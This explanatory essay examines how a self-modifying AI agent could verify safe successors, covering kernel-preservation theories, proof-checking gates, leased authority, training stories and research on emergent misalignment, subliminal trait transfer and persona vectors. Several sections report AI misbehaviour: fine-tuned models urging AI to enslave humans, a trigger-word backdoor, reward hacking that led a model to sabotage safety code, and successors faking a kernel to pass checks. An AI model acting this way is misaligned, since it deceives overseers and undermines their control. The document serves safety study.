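The agent picks the change with the highest value in $\mathrm{Adm}(s)$. $E(s,m)$ has a value only if the successor $m(s)$ keeps the Sovereign Kernel, written $K(m(s)) = 1$. The kernel has three parts:

- Reflective control: no irreversible self-modification can take place without passing through the agent's evaluator. A warehouse agent that let its planner rewrite itself overnight would lack this.
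- Diachronic authorship: the successor continues the agent that evaluated and chose it. A program that an intruder installed under the old agent's name would not.
- Semantic fidelity: the successor keeps the standards by which the agent judges whether an interpretation makes sense. It may adopt an entirely new picture of the world, but it may not corrupt those standards, for instance by allowing itself to read "late" so that no order ever counts as late.

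McFadzean's Reflective Stability Theorem states that such an agent never chooses a change that destroys its kernel. If $m$ destroys the kernel, then $K(m(s)) = 0$, so $E(s,m)$ has no value and $m$ is not in $\mathrm{Adm}(s)$. The agent chooses only from $\mathrm{Adm}(s)$, so it doesn't choose $m$.

The same proof works for any property. An agent that can evaluate only successors with an even number of lines of code will never choose one with an odd number. In *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025), McFadzean agrees with critics who call the theorem a tautology, but replies that all the difficulty is in defining and enforcing the kernel. He compares the theorem to the programming slogan "Well-typed programs do not go wrong." A type system rejects certain faulty programs before they run, such as one that tries to multiply a number by a word.

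This comparison makes the theorem look stronger than it is. The designer of a type system defines which programs the check accepts, separately defines what happens when a program runs, and then has to prove that accepted programs never produce certain errors. McFadzean's theorem has only one definition, so there is no link between two definitions to prove. The equivalent of the type system's proof would be a proof that an actual checking program accepts only changes that preserve the kernel, and McFadzean doesn't claim to have built such a program.

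### "Undefined" and "forbidden"

In *Alignment as Semantic Constraint* (2025), McFadzean argues that an agent that can put a number on its own destruction can also trade it for something else. He therefore doesn't give the agent a total evaluation function with a large penalty for destroying the kernel. Suppose the penalty is a million units. A change with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the kernel then has an expected penalty of 1 unit, so the agent will accept it for a gain of 2. It will accept certain destruction for a gain of more than a million. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because every real action carries some small chance of destroying the kernel. Every action would then have an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent couldn't rank them.

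McFadzean answers that destroying the kernel has no defined value, just as dividing by zero doesn't produce a number. He insists that this is different from forbidding it. In practice the two have the same effect, because an agent that can't evaluate certain changes and an agent that may not choose them will both choose the best remaining change.

An agent seems able to meaningfully evaluate a future in which its evaluator no longer exists. McFadzean claims otherwise, and the distinction would matter if that claim were true. But people who write wills compare futures in which they will not exist. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues scores every future with its present utility function, whatever has happened to the agent by then. The warehouse agent could likewise estimate what would be lost if a printed timetable replaced it. McFadzean's reason, given in *Sequence 12*,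 is that choosing requires the kernel, but an agent needs the kernel only at the moment of choice. The restriction therefore seems to be a designer's decision rather than a consequence of being an agent, though it could still be a good one.

The rule also has the same trouble with small risks as the infinite penalty. In its strict form, it admits a change only if every possible result preserves the kernel, and no physical action can guarantee that. McFadzean grants that such an agent would be unable to act. He proposes a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$ and allows any action whose estimated chance of destroying the kernel is below it. The agent pursues its ordinary objectives while the risk is below $\varepsilon$ and concentrates on reducing the risk when it is above. He compares $\varepsilon$ to the reliability standard for a commercial aircraft, which does not become stricter because engineers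 get better at calculating the risk.

Unlike a penalty, this rule means that if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, no gain, however large, can justify a risk of two in a million. But the agent has to estimate that risk, which means predicting whether the kernel will survive. McFadzean set out to remove prediction from the decision, but he has only reduced it to this one prediction.

The theorem covers only what the agent chooses. McFadzean treats hardware faults, intruders and supply-chain tampering as security failures, which engineers must prevent by other means. But he counts it as inadmissible for the agent to weaken its own protection, for example by switching off the barriers that isolate the kernel from other software.

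McFadzean also handles shutdown separately. An agent can hand over to an authorized successor, or halt when it receives a valid stop signal, without weighing whether stopping would be good in either case. This is meant to avoid the realistic agent's problem of resisting anyone who tries to correct its utility function. He leaves open who should have the authority to send the signal and what happens if someone steals the keys.

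### Why a safe checker rejects safe changes

A real agent needs a program to check whether a change preserves the kernel. Write $K^*$ for whether a successor really has the kernel and $\hat K$ for the checker's verdict. McFadzean and his co-author require

$$\hat K(s) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; K^*(s) = 1$$

but not the reverse. The checker must be sound, so that it never passes a bad change, but it may be incomplete, so that it sometimes rejects a good one. They justify this by Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does, as opposed to how someone wrote it, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

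No program can always tell whether a successor keeps the kernel. Suppose a checker could. Take any program $P$ and build a successor that first runs $P$ and, when $P$ finishes, behaves exactly like the present agent. This successor keeps the kernel if $P$ finishes, but not if $P$ runs forever, because then it never evaluates anything. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given $P$ finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every $P$.

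A checker that always gives an answer must therefore get some cases wrong, and if it is sound, its mistakes will all be false rejections. For example, it could run $P$ for an hour and reject the successor if $P$ hasn't finished. It would never pass a successor that hangs, but it would reject one that needed 61 minutes. A longer limit would pass more good successors, but never all of them.

Rice's theorem still allows two kinds of check. A checker can always determine whether a successor's evaluator is identical to the old one, character for character, because the theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can also verify that a change is safe if whoever proposes it includes a proof, because the theorem concerns programs that come without one. Checking a proof is routine even if finding it was very hard.

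False rejections can still leave the agent worse off. The warehouse agent valued B at 130 if retraining had gone well, against 110 for A. A checker that couldn't confirm that B keeps the kernel would reject it, and if B was sound, the agent would lose 20. McFadzean accepts this loss and calls it a safety tax. In *Explaining Axionic Alignment I* (2025), he accepts even a checker that rejects every change, since the agent could still plan and act but not rewrite itself. He prefers that to the risk of corruption, though he doesn't promise that such an agent could keep up with less careful competitors.

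### Changes that carry their own proof

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin describes systems that accept a change to themselves only if it comes with a proof. Amin is a computer scientist at Harvard, and this was an invited paper for the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science. It is about reflective programming languages, in which a program can alter its own interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions. Researchers built several in the 1980s and 1990s, but it was very hard to prove anything about a program that could change the meaning of its own instructions.

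In Amin's scheme, a proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, and a small, trusted gate checks the evidence. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the gate rejects any proposal whose proof is wrong.

Her worked example alters the rule that an interpreter uses to apply one thing to others. In the language she uses, `(+ 1 2)` means "apply addition to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression `(2 3 4)` would mean "apply 2 to 3 and 4", which gives no result because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes it multiply the numbers, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. Another doubles every numerical result. In *lean-emerald*, a simplified version of her system, a gate that accepts everything installs both changes, with these results:

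| Expression | Original rule | With multiplication | With multiplication and doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| `(2 3 4)` | No result | 24 | 48 |

The proof-checking gate admits multiplication and refuses doubling. It requires a proof that the new rule $r'$ is a conservative extension of the old rule $r$, which means that

$$\text{for every call } c, \text{ if } r(c) = v \text{ then } r'(c) = v$$

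Wherever the old rule gave a result, the new one must give the same result. Adding multiplication passes because it affects only calls that used to fail. Doubling sums changes `(+ 1 2)` from 3 to 6, so there can be no valid proof that the new rule preserves the old results.

In *lean-emerald*, the gate is a list of approved changes, each with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean. If the list is empty, the gate rejects every change. Amin proves that after any series of approved changes, the interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original. She also proves that any program without side effects that gave a result before the changes still gives the same result.

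McFadzean's proposal lacks theorems like these. Amin defines what the gate checks separately from what happens when programs run, so the proof connecting them adds new information. The guarantee is quite narrow. The gate doesn't check whether anyone wants numbers to multiply. It preserves existing results but allows errors to become results, so a user who means to type `(+ 2 3 4)` and leaves out the plus sign used to get no answer, and now gets 24 instead of the intended 9.

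### Who checks the checker

If an agent can edit its checker freely, it can install any change by first making the checker accept it. Amin's *lean-grey* shows this in a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. Every level has a policy that controls which changes it accepts, and a program can replace that policy from the level above. In one test, the initial policy rejects every change, including one that adds multiplication. The program replaces it with a policy that accepts everything, then adds multiplication. Multiplication is harmless, but under the same policy a program can also install a rule that makes the basic operations return 0.

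Amin proves that no program can do such damage if every policy in the tower, and every policy that a program could install, allows only conservative extensions. This assumption has to come from outside the tower, because each level can check changes to the levels below it but not to itself. She also proves that the system is unsafe without the assumption, but leaves open whether a program inside the tower could verify it.

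To prevent such two-step changes, McFadzean and his co-author restrict upgrades to the checker. An upgrade that only adds tests is safe, because a stricter checker passes fewer changes. But an agent limited to such upgrades would never accept a kind of change that it now rejects. To accept more kinds of change, it needs a proof that the new checker is still sound.

This leads back to Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from proving that its own system of proof is trustworthy. According to the summary of *Beyond Vingean Reflection*, McFadzean believes that his approach avoids the problem because changes that destroy the kernel are undefined, so they never appear as false statements that the agent might be tricked into proving. Suppose, though, that the checker passes a change $m$ when it finds a proof in $T$ that $m$ preserves the kernel. Before relying on the checker, the predecessor would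 like to prove in $T$ that

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Kernel}(m) \to \mathrm{Kernel}(m) \quad \text{for every } m$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for changes that it already proves safe. Whether $E$ gives bad changes a low value or no value makes no difference, because the agent's difficulty is knowing which changes are bad. The agent can act on the checker's verdict without proving that the checker is sound, but then the agent's designers have to establish soundness themselves.

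A checker that only compares files avoids the obstacle. The agent can prove that the checker reports a match only when the files match, because this doesn't involve trusting any other proofs. This works because the property is simple, and it would work just as well if the agent treated other changes as forbidden.

Amin's *climber* is an example of outside support. It starts with a simple logic, $T_0$, and lets a language model propose new axioms, each with a Lean-checked proof that the axiom is true. One acceptable axiom scheme is that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. The enlarged system can then prove that $T_0$ is consistent, which $T_0$ cannot. This works because Lean is much stronger than $T_0$, just as an agent that reasons in $T{+}1$ can trust one that reasons in $T$. The example is modest, since $T_0$ is too weak to prove anything interesting about provability.

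Stronger systems also need an extra assumption to prove their own soundness. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on proving within higher-order logic, which many proof checkers use, that the logic itself is sound. They describe an extra assumption as unavoidable, and show that it is enough to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. For a practical checker this is probably a smaller worry than a bug in its code, but it means that confidence in a checker can't come from that checker alone.

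### A, B and C under the kernel test

A replaces the planner. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* lists new planners among the changes an agent may make, as long as they don't bypass the evaluator. By Rice's theorem, no checker can tell for every possible planner whether it will ever try to write to the evaluator's files. The warehouse agent can avoid this problem by running the planner in an isolated process that can only output schedules. It then has to check the isolation instead of the planner, and one check covers all future planners.

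Amin's condition would be wrong for A. A conservative extension of the old planner must produce the same schedule whenever the old planner produced one, so the agent would have to reject a planner that found a better schedule.

B is much harder to approve. McFadzean welcomes better models of the world, but B's retraining may also have changed the evaluator. Showing that B has semantic fidelity would require a precise definition of the agent's standards of interpretation and a proof about an entire neural network. Without these, the agent must reject B, even if B is the best successor available.

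Whether C passes depends on the details. If the new evaluator contains a permanent shortcut that installs small updates without evaluating them, C lacks reflective control and fails. The case is less clear if the evaluator has no shortcut but treats the two halves of a long aisle as separate aisles. The written objective still forbids people and forklifts from sharing an aisle, but a person and a forklift can now work at opposite ends of one. This may be a sensible refinement or the kind of corruption that semantic fidelity ought to prevent. According to *I.1*, the successor's interpretation must stay within a "constrained equivalence class", but the warehouse agent can't determine from this requirement whether the two readings of "aisle" are equivalent.

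C could also drop the rule about forklifts altogether. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* allows an agent to discard goals it considers obsolete and adopt new values, because fixed values would preserve any mistakes in them. The kernel protects the agent's ability to revise its goals, so an agent that used this ability to stop caring about people's safety would still pass.

### What belongs in the core

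McFadzean concedes that an agent which preserves its kernel may pursue dangerous goals. He calls the result secure but not friendly, and one reviewer compared it to a nuclear launch silo. *Sequence 12* adds that an agent authorized by destructive people will consistently act destructively. McFadzean replies that integrity must come first, because it makes no sense to talk about the values of an agent that can't hold any. This may not satisfy someone who has to decide whether to run the agent. If its goals are bad, stability makes things worse, since an unstable agent might lose them.

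The warehouse owner could deal with the forklifts by adding the rule to the core. But a core that contains particular values also preserves any mistakes in them. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which doesn't use McFadzean's theory, describes the same dilemma, in which fixed values may lock in a mistaken morality, while changeable values may drift until we no longer recognize them as moral. It concludes that the key challenge is choosing what to preserve.

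McFadzean's own choice shifted within a day. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification*, dated 13 December 2025, requires an agent to preserve four structures:

- its sense of itself as one agent over time
- its ability to compare possible futures as its own
- its ability to revise its preferences
- a general concept of agency, which stops it from claiming that only its own agency matters

The formal paper of 14 December has the three-part kernel instead. The two lists overlap, and McFadzean may regard them as descriptions of the same thing, but they would allow different changes. A successor that treats other agents as mere objects fails on the fourth structure but could pass all three parts of the kernel. The later *Axionic Agency FAQ* gives five commitments. If the kernel were whatever an agent needs in order to choose, as McFadzean argues, its contents should be easier to list. More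 likely, a designer has to choose the core and defend that choice, probably by predicting what would go wrong without it.

The core may also not last. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a short online post, argues that a highly capable mind changes deeply as it learns, and that its strong pursuit of goals puts pressure on every part of it, so only the parts it can't do without survive. McFadzean could answer that an agent needs its kernel to choose at all. That reply doesn't cover a rule about forklifts, which the agent could easily do without. The owner would have to enforce such a rule against an agent that may have good reasons, by its own standards, to get around it.

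### Strict checking and stasis

McFadzean's later papers report experiments. *Axionic Papers*, the index to a reader's notes on the papers, describes the notes as interpretations and names the Axionic Agency Lab as the authoritative source. The reader got through the first 68 papers in about three days, so the notes are best used to learn what the experiments were, not to verify them.

The most relevant experiment tested a hypothesis called kernel non-simulability, which holds that a system without a real kernel can't imitate one indefinitely under pressure. *Axionic Agency VI.5 — Kernel Non-Simulability and the Stasis Regime* describes a control program that treated the kernel's rules as its own obligations, and simulators that treated them as outside constraints and looked for changes that would satisfy the checker. For both, every action had to be traceable to the program's own evaluation,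 no change could destroy or bypass the rules, and the program could not delegate its power to act.

An adversary searched for changes that the checker would barely accept. It could see why changes were rejected and whether a program had come close to failing, but not how the checker worked. It first kept the programs near the point of failure for a long time, then tried to make them fail by weakening them slightly. The experimenters defined failure in advance, and counted an accepted change only if it affected how a program made decisions or checked itself.

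Every program followed the rules, but in most runs the checker eventually rejected every substantive change. This happened to the control program in every run, before any simulator had failed. Each new change had to preserve the program's ability to trace its actions, reject bad changes and detect delegation, and eventually no change could be shown to do so. *The Stasis Regime* (2025) compares this to a government that requires an impact assessment for every regulation, including the regulations on impact assessments.

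The experiment used a toy model with a finite set of possible changes, which may run out whatever the rules are. The notes reply, fairly, that real systems also change themselves only through limited channels, such as programming interfaces and certification procedures. But a limited channel can still allow an endless variety of changes, as a programming language does. Amin's gate shows that a strict checker needn't reach stasis, since she places no limit on how many approved changes a program can install. She can do this partly because each proof covers every call at once. To avoid stasis, the notes similarly suggest replacing step-by-step tracing with general proofs. They also suggest checking only a sample of changes, which reduces accountability, and delegating some decisions temporarily, which transfers some of the agent's authority.

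### Successors that only appear to have the core

A successor might keep only the appearance of a kernel to get past the checker. McFadzean replies with the non-simulability hypothesis. According to the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, a theorem shows that any system that can bind itself to its choices and still go on choosing must really have a kernel.

Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't help the checker very much. It applies only to systems that actually bind themselves in this way, and the predecessor doesn't know whether its successor is one of them. A deceptive successor could pass inspection, wait, and drop the pretence later. The stasis experiment doesn't support the hypothesis either, since none of the simulators failed. Because the control program froze first, the rules set in advance meant that the result counted neither for the hypothesis nor for the simulators.

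In another of the experiments, a checker judged successors by their origin. *Authority Without Identity* (2026) describes two successors with the same state, behaviour and explanations. The checker accepted one and rejected the other before either had acted, because the rejected one lacked a trusted origin. A computer can similarly refuse to install a software update that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. This protects against an intruder who makes a perfect copy of the agent, but not against a fault that the predecessor unknowingly put into an authorized successor.

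### Authority for a limited time

*Authority After Reflection* summarizes a remedy for stasis that McFadzean proposed in January 2026. The kernel stays as it is and keeps the authority to approve successors. Improvement happens in the successors, which may be sophisticated and impossible to understand but have no authority of their own. The kernel lends them authority through leases, which expire unless the kernel renews them. Each lease specifies what the successor may do, for how long, and what would end the lease early.

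For instance, the warehouse agent could let B schedule docks 1 to 4 for a week, provided B doesn't touch any other component. The agent would only have to check that B kept to these limits, without needing a proof about B's weights. At the end of the week, it could renew the lease or take the docks back. This lets the agent use a successor that the strict kernel test would have rejected, but its decision now depends partly on watching B and not only on the change that produced B.

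Reversion takes away a successor's authority but doesn't undo what the successor has already done. If B sends a forklift into an occupied aisle on Tuesday, ending the lease on Wednesday won't help the person who was working there. So the agent should lease out only work where it could tolerate the worst mistake B might make before the lease ends.

The kernel can also renew a lease only while it can check the lease's conditions. Since the kernel doesn't improve, a sufficiently advanced successor will eventually need permission for things the kernel can't assess, and renewal then has to stop. McFadzean calls this limit the competence horizon. Stasis still occurs at this limit, though everyone can now see where and why. The summary leaves open whether some successors would be too advanced for the kernel ever to authorize.

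Leases also work only if the predecessor can take its authority back. *Alignment After Agency* (2026) asks whether this can happen before a system becomes coherent enough to get round its controls. If B has found a way to send instructions directly to the forklifts, it can keep doing so after its lease ends.

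## Judging a trained successor by how it was trained

The strict kernel test rejects B because nobody can prove that its network keeps the agent's standards. But the agent chose the starting weights, the logs and the training method, so it knows exactly how B came about and could try to approve B on that basis.

Training changes a network in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

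$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is all the weights at step $k$, $L_k$ is the error on that step's examples, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The formula describes the change completely but doesn't show what the change preserves. Unlike an edit to the planner's code, which leaves every other line as it was, a training step can alter anything the network does, and only the examples preserve its abilities. If the logs contain no jobs in the cold store, B's estimates there may drift as the network adjusts to everything else.

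Harmless examples can do damage in this way. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose from about 5 per cent to about 32 per cent.

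For a trained successor, the class of admissible changes therefore has to be a class of training procedures, defined by such things as the starting weights, the data, what the training rewards and how long it lasts. Someone also has to show that procedures in the class preserve the property in question. Formal verification can sometimes show this for a change to code, but for training the evidence comes mostly from the results of other training runs.

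### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a format for arguments about training, called a training story, in *How Do We Become Confident in the Safety of a Machine Learning System?* (2021). The training goal describes the network the developer wants, including how it should work internally, and explains why that network would be good to have. The training rationale then explains why this training should produce that network instead of another that scores equally well.

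Suppose a developer wants a network that recognizes cats by their ears, fur and shape, as people do. If most of the cats in the training pictures are on sofas, a network that recognizes sofas will score nearly as well. The rationale has to explain why the training won't produce the sofa network. Hubinger allows two kinds of reason. A constraint rules out some networks, as a training picture of a cat on a lawn would rule out the sofa network. A nudge makes some of the remaining networks more likely than others, for example because training tends to find simpler solutions first.

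For B, the goal might be a network that estimates a job's length from the load, the distance and the equipment. The constraint is that B must match two years of logged jobs. That excludes most networks, but not one that has learned to expect fast work on Tuesdays because the Tuesday supervisor signs jobs off early. The agent would need another reason to think B hasn't learned this, or would have to remove the supervisor's records before training.

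The format separates a wrong goal from a wrong rationale, two mistakes that look the same in a finished model. *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking*, one reader's notes on Hubinger's post, first evaluates the goal by how good and how capable a system that met it would be. An evaluator then has to judge the rationale, the case that the training would produce such a system. Better data won't help if the goal was wrong, but if only the rationale was wrong, the developer can keep the goal and change the training.

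The strength of a training story depends on the evidence for its rationale. One commenter thought Hubinger was relying mainly on precedent, meaning that similar training had given acceptable results before. Hubinger denied this and said that examining how a network works internally is probably the only plausible way to reach high confidence in a training process. He added that developers can do this during training, so they don't have to get everything right beforehand.

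The warehouse agent could still use precedent. It had retrained its network only once, so it had no fault rate to use when it valued B. Suppose 200 other warehouses have used the same procedure, and 4 of them got a faulty network. With a 2 per cent chance of a fault, B is worth $130 - 630 \times 0.02 = 117.4$, which is more than A's 110. The agent can use the 2 per cent rate only if its own training run is like theirs in every respect that affects the outcome, and experiments on language models show that this is hard to judge.

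### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each exchange, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The data contained nothing about ethics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered that AI systems should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous suggestions to users who said they were bored.

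This is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Another copy of GPT-4o rated about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers to eight questions as misaligned, meaning clearly contrary to human interests. The researchers had chosen these questions because they brought the effect out, and the rate was about 6 per cent on a larger set fixed in advance.

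The comparison models are the most useful part for someone who has to approve a training run.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | None |
| 6,000 exchanges with secure code | None |
| 6,000 exchanges with flawed code, undisclosed | About 20 per cent |
| The same flawed code, which the user requests for a security class | Almost none |

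The last two datasets contain the same code and differ only in what the user asked for, so a reviewer who read only the assistant's side could not tell them apart. The third dataset also fits a reassuring description, "examples of working code that answers a programmer's request", so a rule that allowed training of that kind would have allowed it.

Testing the successor could also have missed the problem. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the user's message included a particular trigger word, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. An approver who didn't know the word would have seen the model pass, but could have noticed from the training data that a meaningless word always came before a security flaw.

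Other groups have found the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. So it isn't limited to code or to one company's model.

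Developers can also cause it by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

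The wording of the training instructions again made a large difference. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This may be because a model that cheats against instructions learns to be the kind of system that breaks them, while one that cheats with permission learns only how to do a task.

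It is less clear whether a different training schedule could teach the narrow task without the wider effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one dataset and found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and was better aligned in general. They also recorded the original model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, before the narrow training. From these they could partly predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be. The damage therefore varies between questions in a partly predictable way, and an approver may be able to find out in advance which questions to test.

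These experiments make the figure of 4 faults in 200 less reliable for the warehouse. If the other warehouses logged honest mistakes and this one's staff falsified times to hide unsafe work, the two sets of logs might look alike. The agent would need to know how its records were produced before it could rely on a fault rate from other warehouses.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where even a careful reading of the training data doesn't reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that wasn't just numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal in many different wordings, the new copy chose owls more than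 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Training on numbers from a model that had no instruction about owls didn't have this effect.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned by training it on flawed code, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it produced. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of open questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

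The transfer depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, and according to the paper they started from the same initial weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

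Cloud and colleagues also give a proof that explains why the starting point is important. A simplified version goes as follows. The teacher and the student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and training for some trait then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, which moves its weights by

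$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta$$

for some small positive $\eta$. To see whether this step is in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two shifts:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is. If the teacher's shift came from a training step towards loving owls, the student's step can't make it love owls less, and will usually make it love them slightly more. A student that starts with different weights has a different $J_x$, so the result no longer follows.

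The proof covers one tiny step and assumes that the student copies the teacher's full output. The experiments used many steps and ordinary text, so the proof helps explain the effect but doesn't show how strong it will be.

Later work suggests that this transfer can be fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. When they left those places out of training, most of the transfer disappeared. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. Developers could reword generated data as a precaution, but most approvers would want a more reliable safeguard.

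Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait by reading the data, but the models couldn't do so reliably. A record of where the data came from would have been much more informative. An approver who knows that a misaligned model wrote the lists, and that the student started from the same weights as that model, has good reason to reject the run without finding anything wrong in any list. Inspecting the data or describing it as "random numbers" can't replace this record.

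The same distinction applies to B's logs. If scanners on the forklifts recorded every job's length, the figures came from the warehouse. But if the scanners fail on one job in ten and the agent fills each gap with its old network's estimate, B learns partly from its predecessor. If B also starts from the same initial weights as the old network, these estimates may pull it towards the old network's peculiarities, including some unrelated to those jobs. The agent could avoid this by leaving the gaps empty.

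### Forecasting a trait from the training data

Developers may also be able to measure in advance how a dataset will change a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Arditi and colleagues examined three traits: malice, flattery and making things up. To find the vector for malice, they asked a model the same questions under instructions to be malicious and under instructions not to be. They averaged its internal activations in each case and subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the model tends to act more maliciously when its activations lie further along it.

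The forecast compares the answers in a training set with the answers the model would have given anyway. Let $x_i$ be a training question, $y_i$ the answer in the dataset, $y_i'$ the untrained model's own answer, $a$ the model's average activation as it processes an answer, and $v$ the vector for the trait, scaled to length 1. The score of a dataset with $n$ examples is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i) - a(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot v$$

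If the score is well above zero, the dataset's answers are further along the trait's direction than the model's own, and training on them should strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because some questions produce flattering answers from any model, and training on those answers would change little.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on a range of datasets. Some datasets displayed a trait openly. Others contained only mistakes in medicine, mathematics or code, but these also strengthened malice, flattery and fabrication to varying degrees. The score, which they could compute before training, predicted the strength of each trait afterwards. They also measured how far training had moved each model's activations along a trait's vector. That shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model's answers showed the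 trait.

They also tested the score on real conversations between users and chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. This held even after another language model had removed every conversation that visibly showed the trait, so the score detected something that model had missed when reading the text.

The method only works for traits that someone has named first, and the evidence for it comes from small models. The vectors also separate traits less precisely than the correlations suggest. A vector for one trait often predicted another trait fairly well, possibly because bad data tends to strengthen several traits at once.

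An approver could use the score under either rule. If the approver rejects a dataset because its score predicts a malicious successor, the decision is behavioural, even though nobody has run the successor. Rejecting every dataset that scores above a fixed limit would be transformation authorization. The second rule is easier to audit, but whoever sets the limit has to justify it with results from earlier successors.

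### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has proposed making such arguments a condition for training its most capable models. The argument would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. They usually support a decision to deploy a system, but OpenAI wants to use them earlier, while the system is still changing.

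In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which the company's tests had missed before employees began using it. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment.

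OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

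*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (The Indian Express) describes the technical guidelines, and *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, in Chinese) covers the rules about responsibility. The guidelines fall into three groups.

| What the guidelines concern | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The training process | Check the training data with AI agents and by hand; penalize cheating instead of rewarding it; keep automated graders from reading the model's reasoning; trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned |
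| The model's behaviour | Measure how often the model recognizes a test, and stop the run above a set level; monitor its actions live for signs of misalignment |
| Containment and control | Attack the training environment with partly trained versions of the model to find weaknesses; store records where nobody can alter them; pause a run automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time |

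The rules about process fit the experiments well. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to reward cheating, even on tasks where it does no harm. Tracing a model's later uses makes sense if traits can pass through unrelated data. If OpenAI discovers that a model is misaligned after it has generated data for three others or graded their work, the company has to find all three, and reading the data may not be enough to show that they are unaffected.

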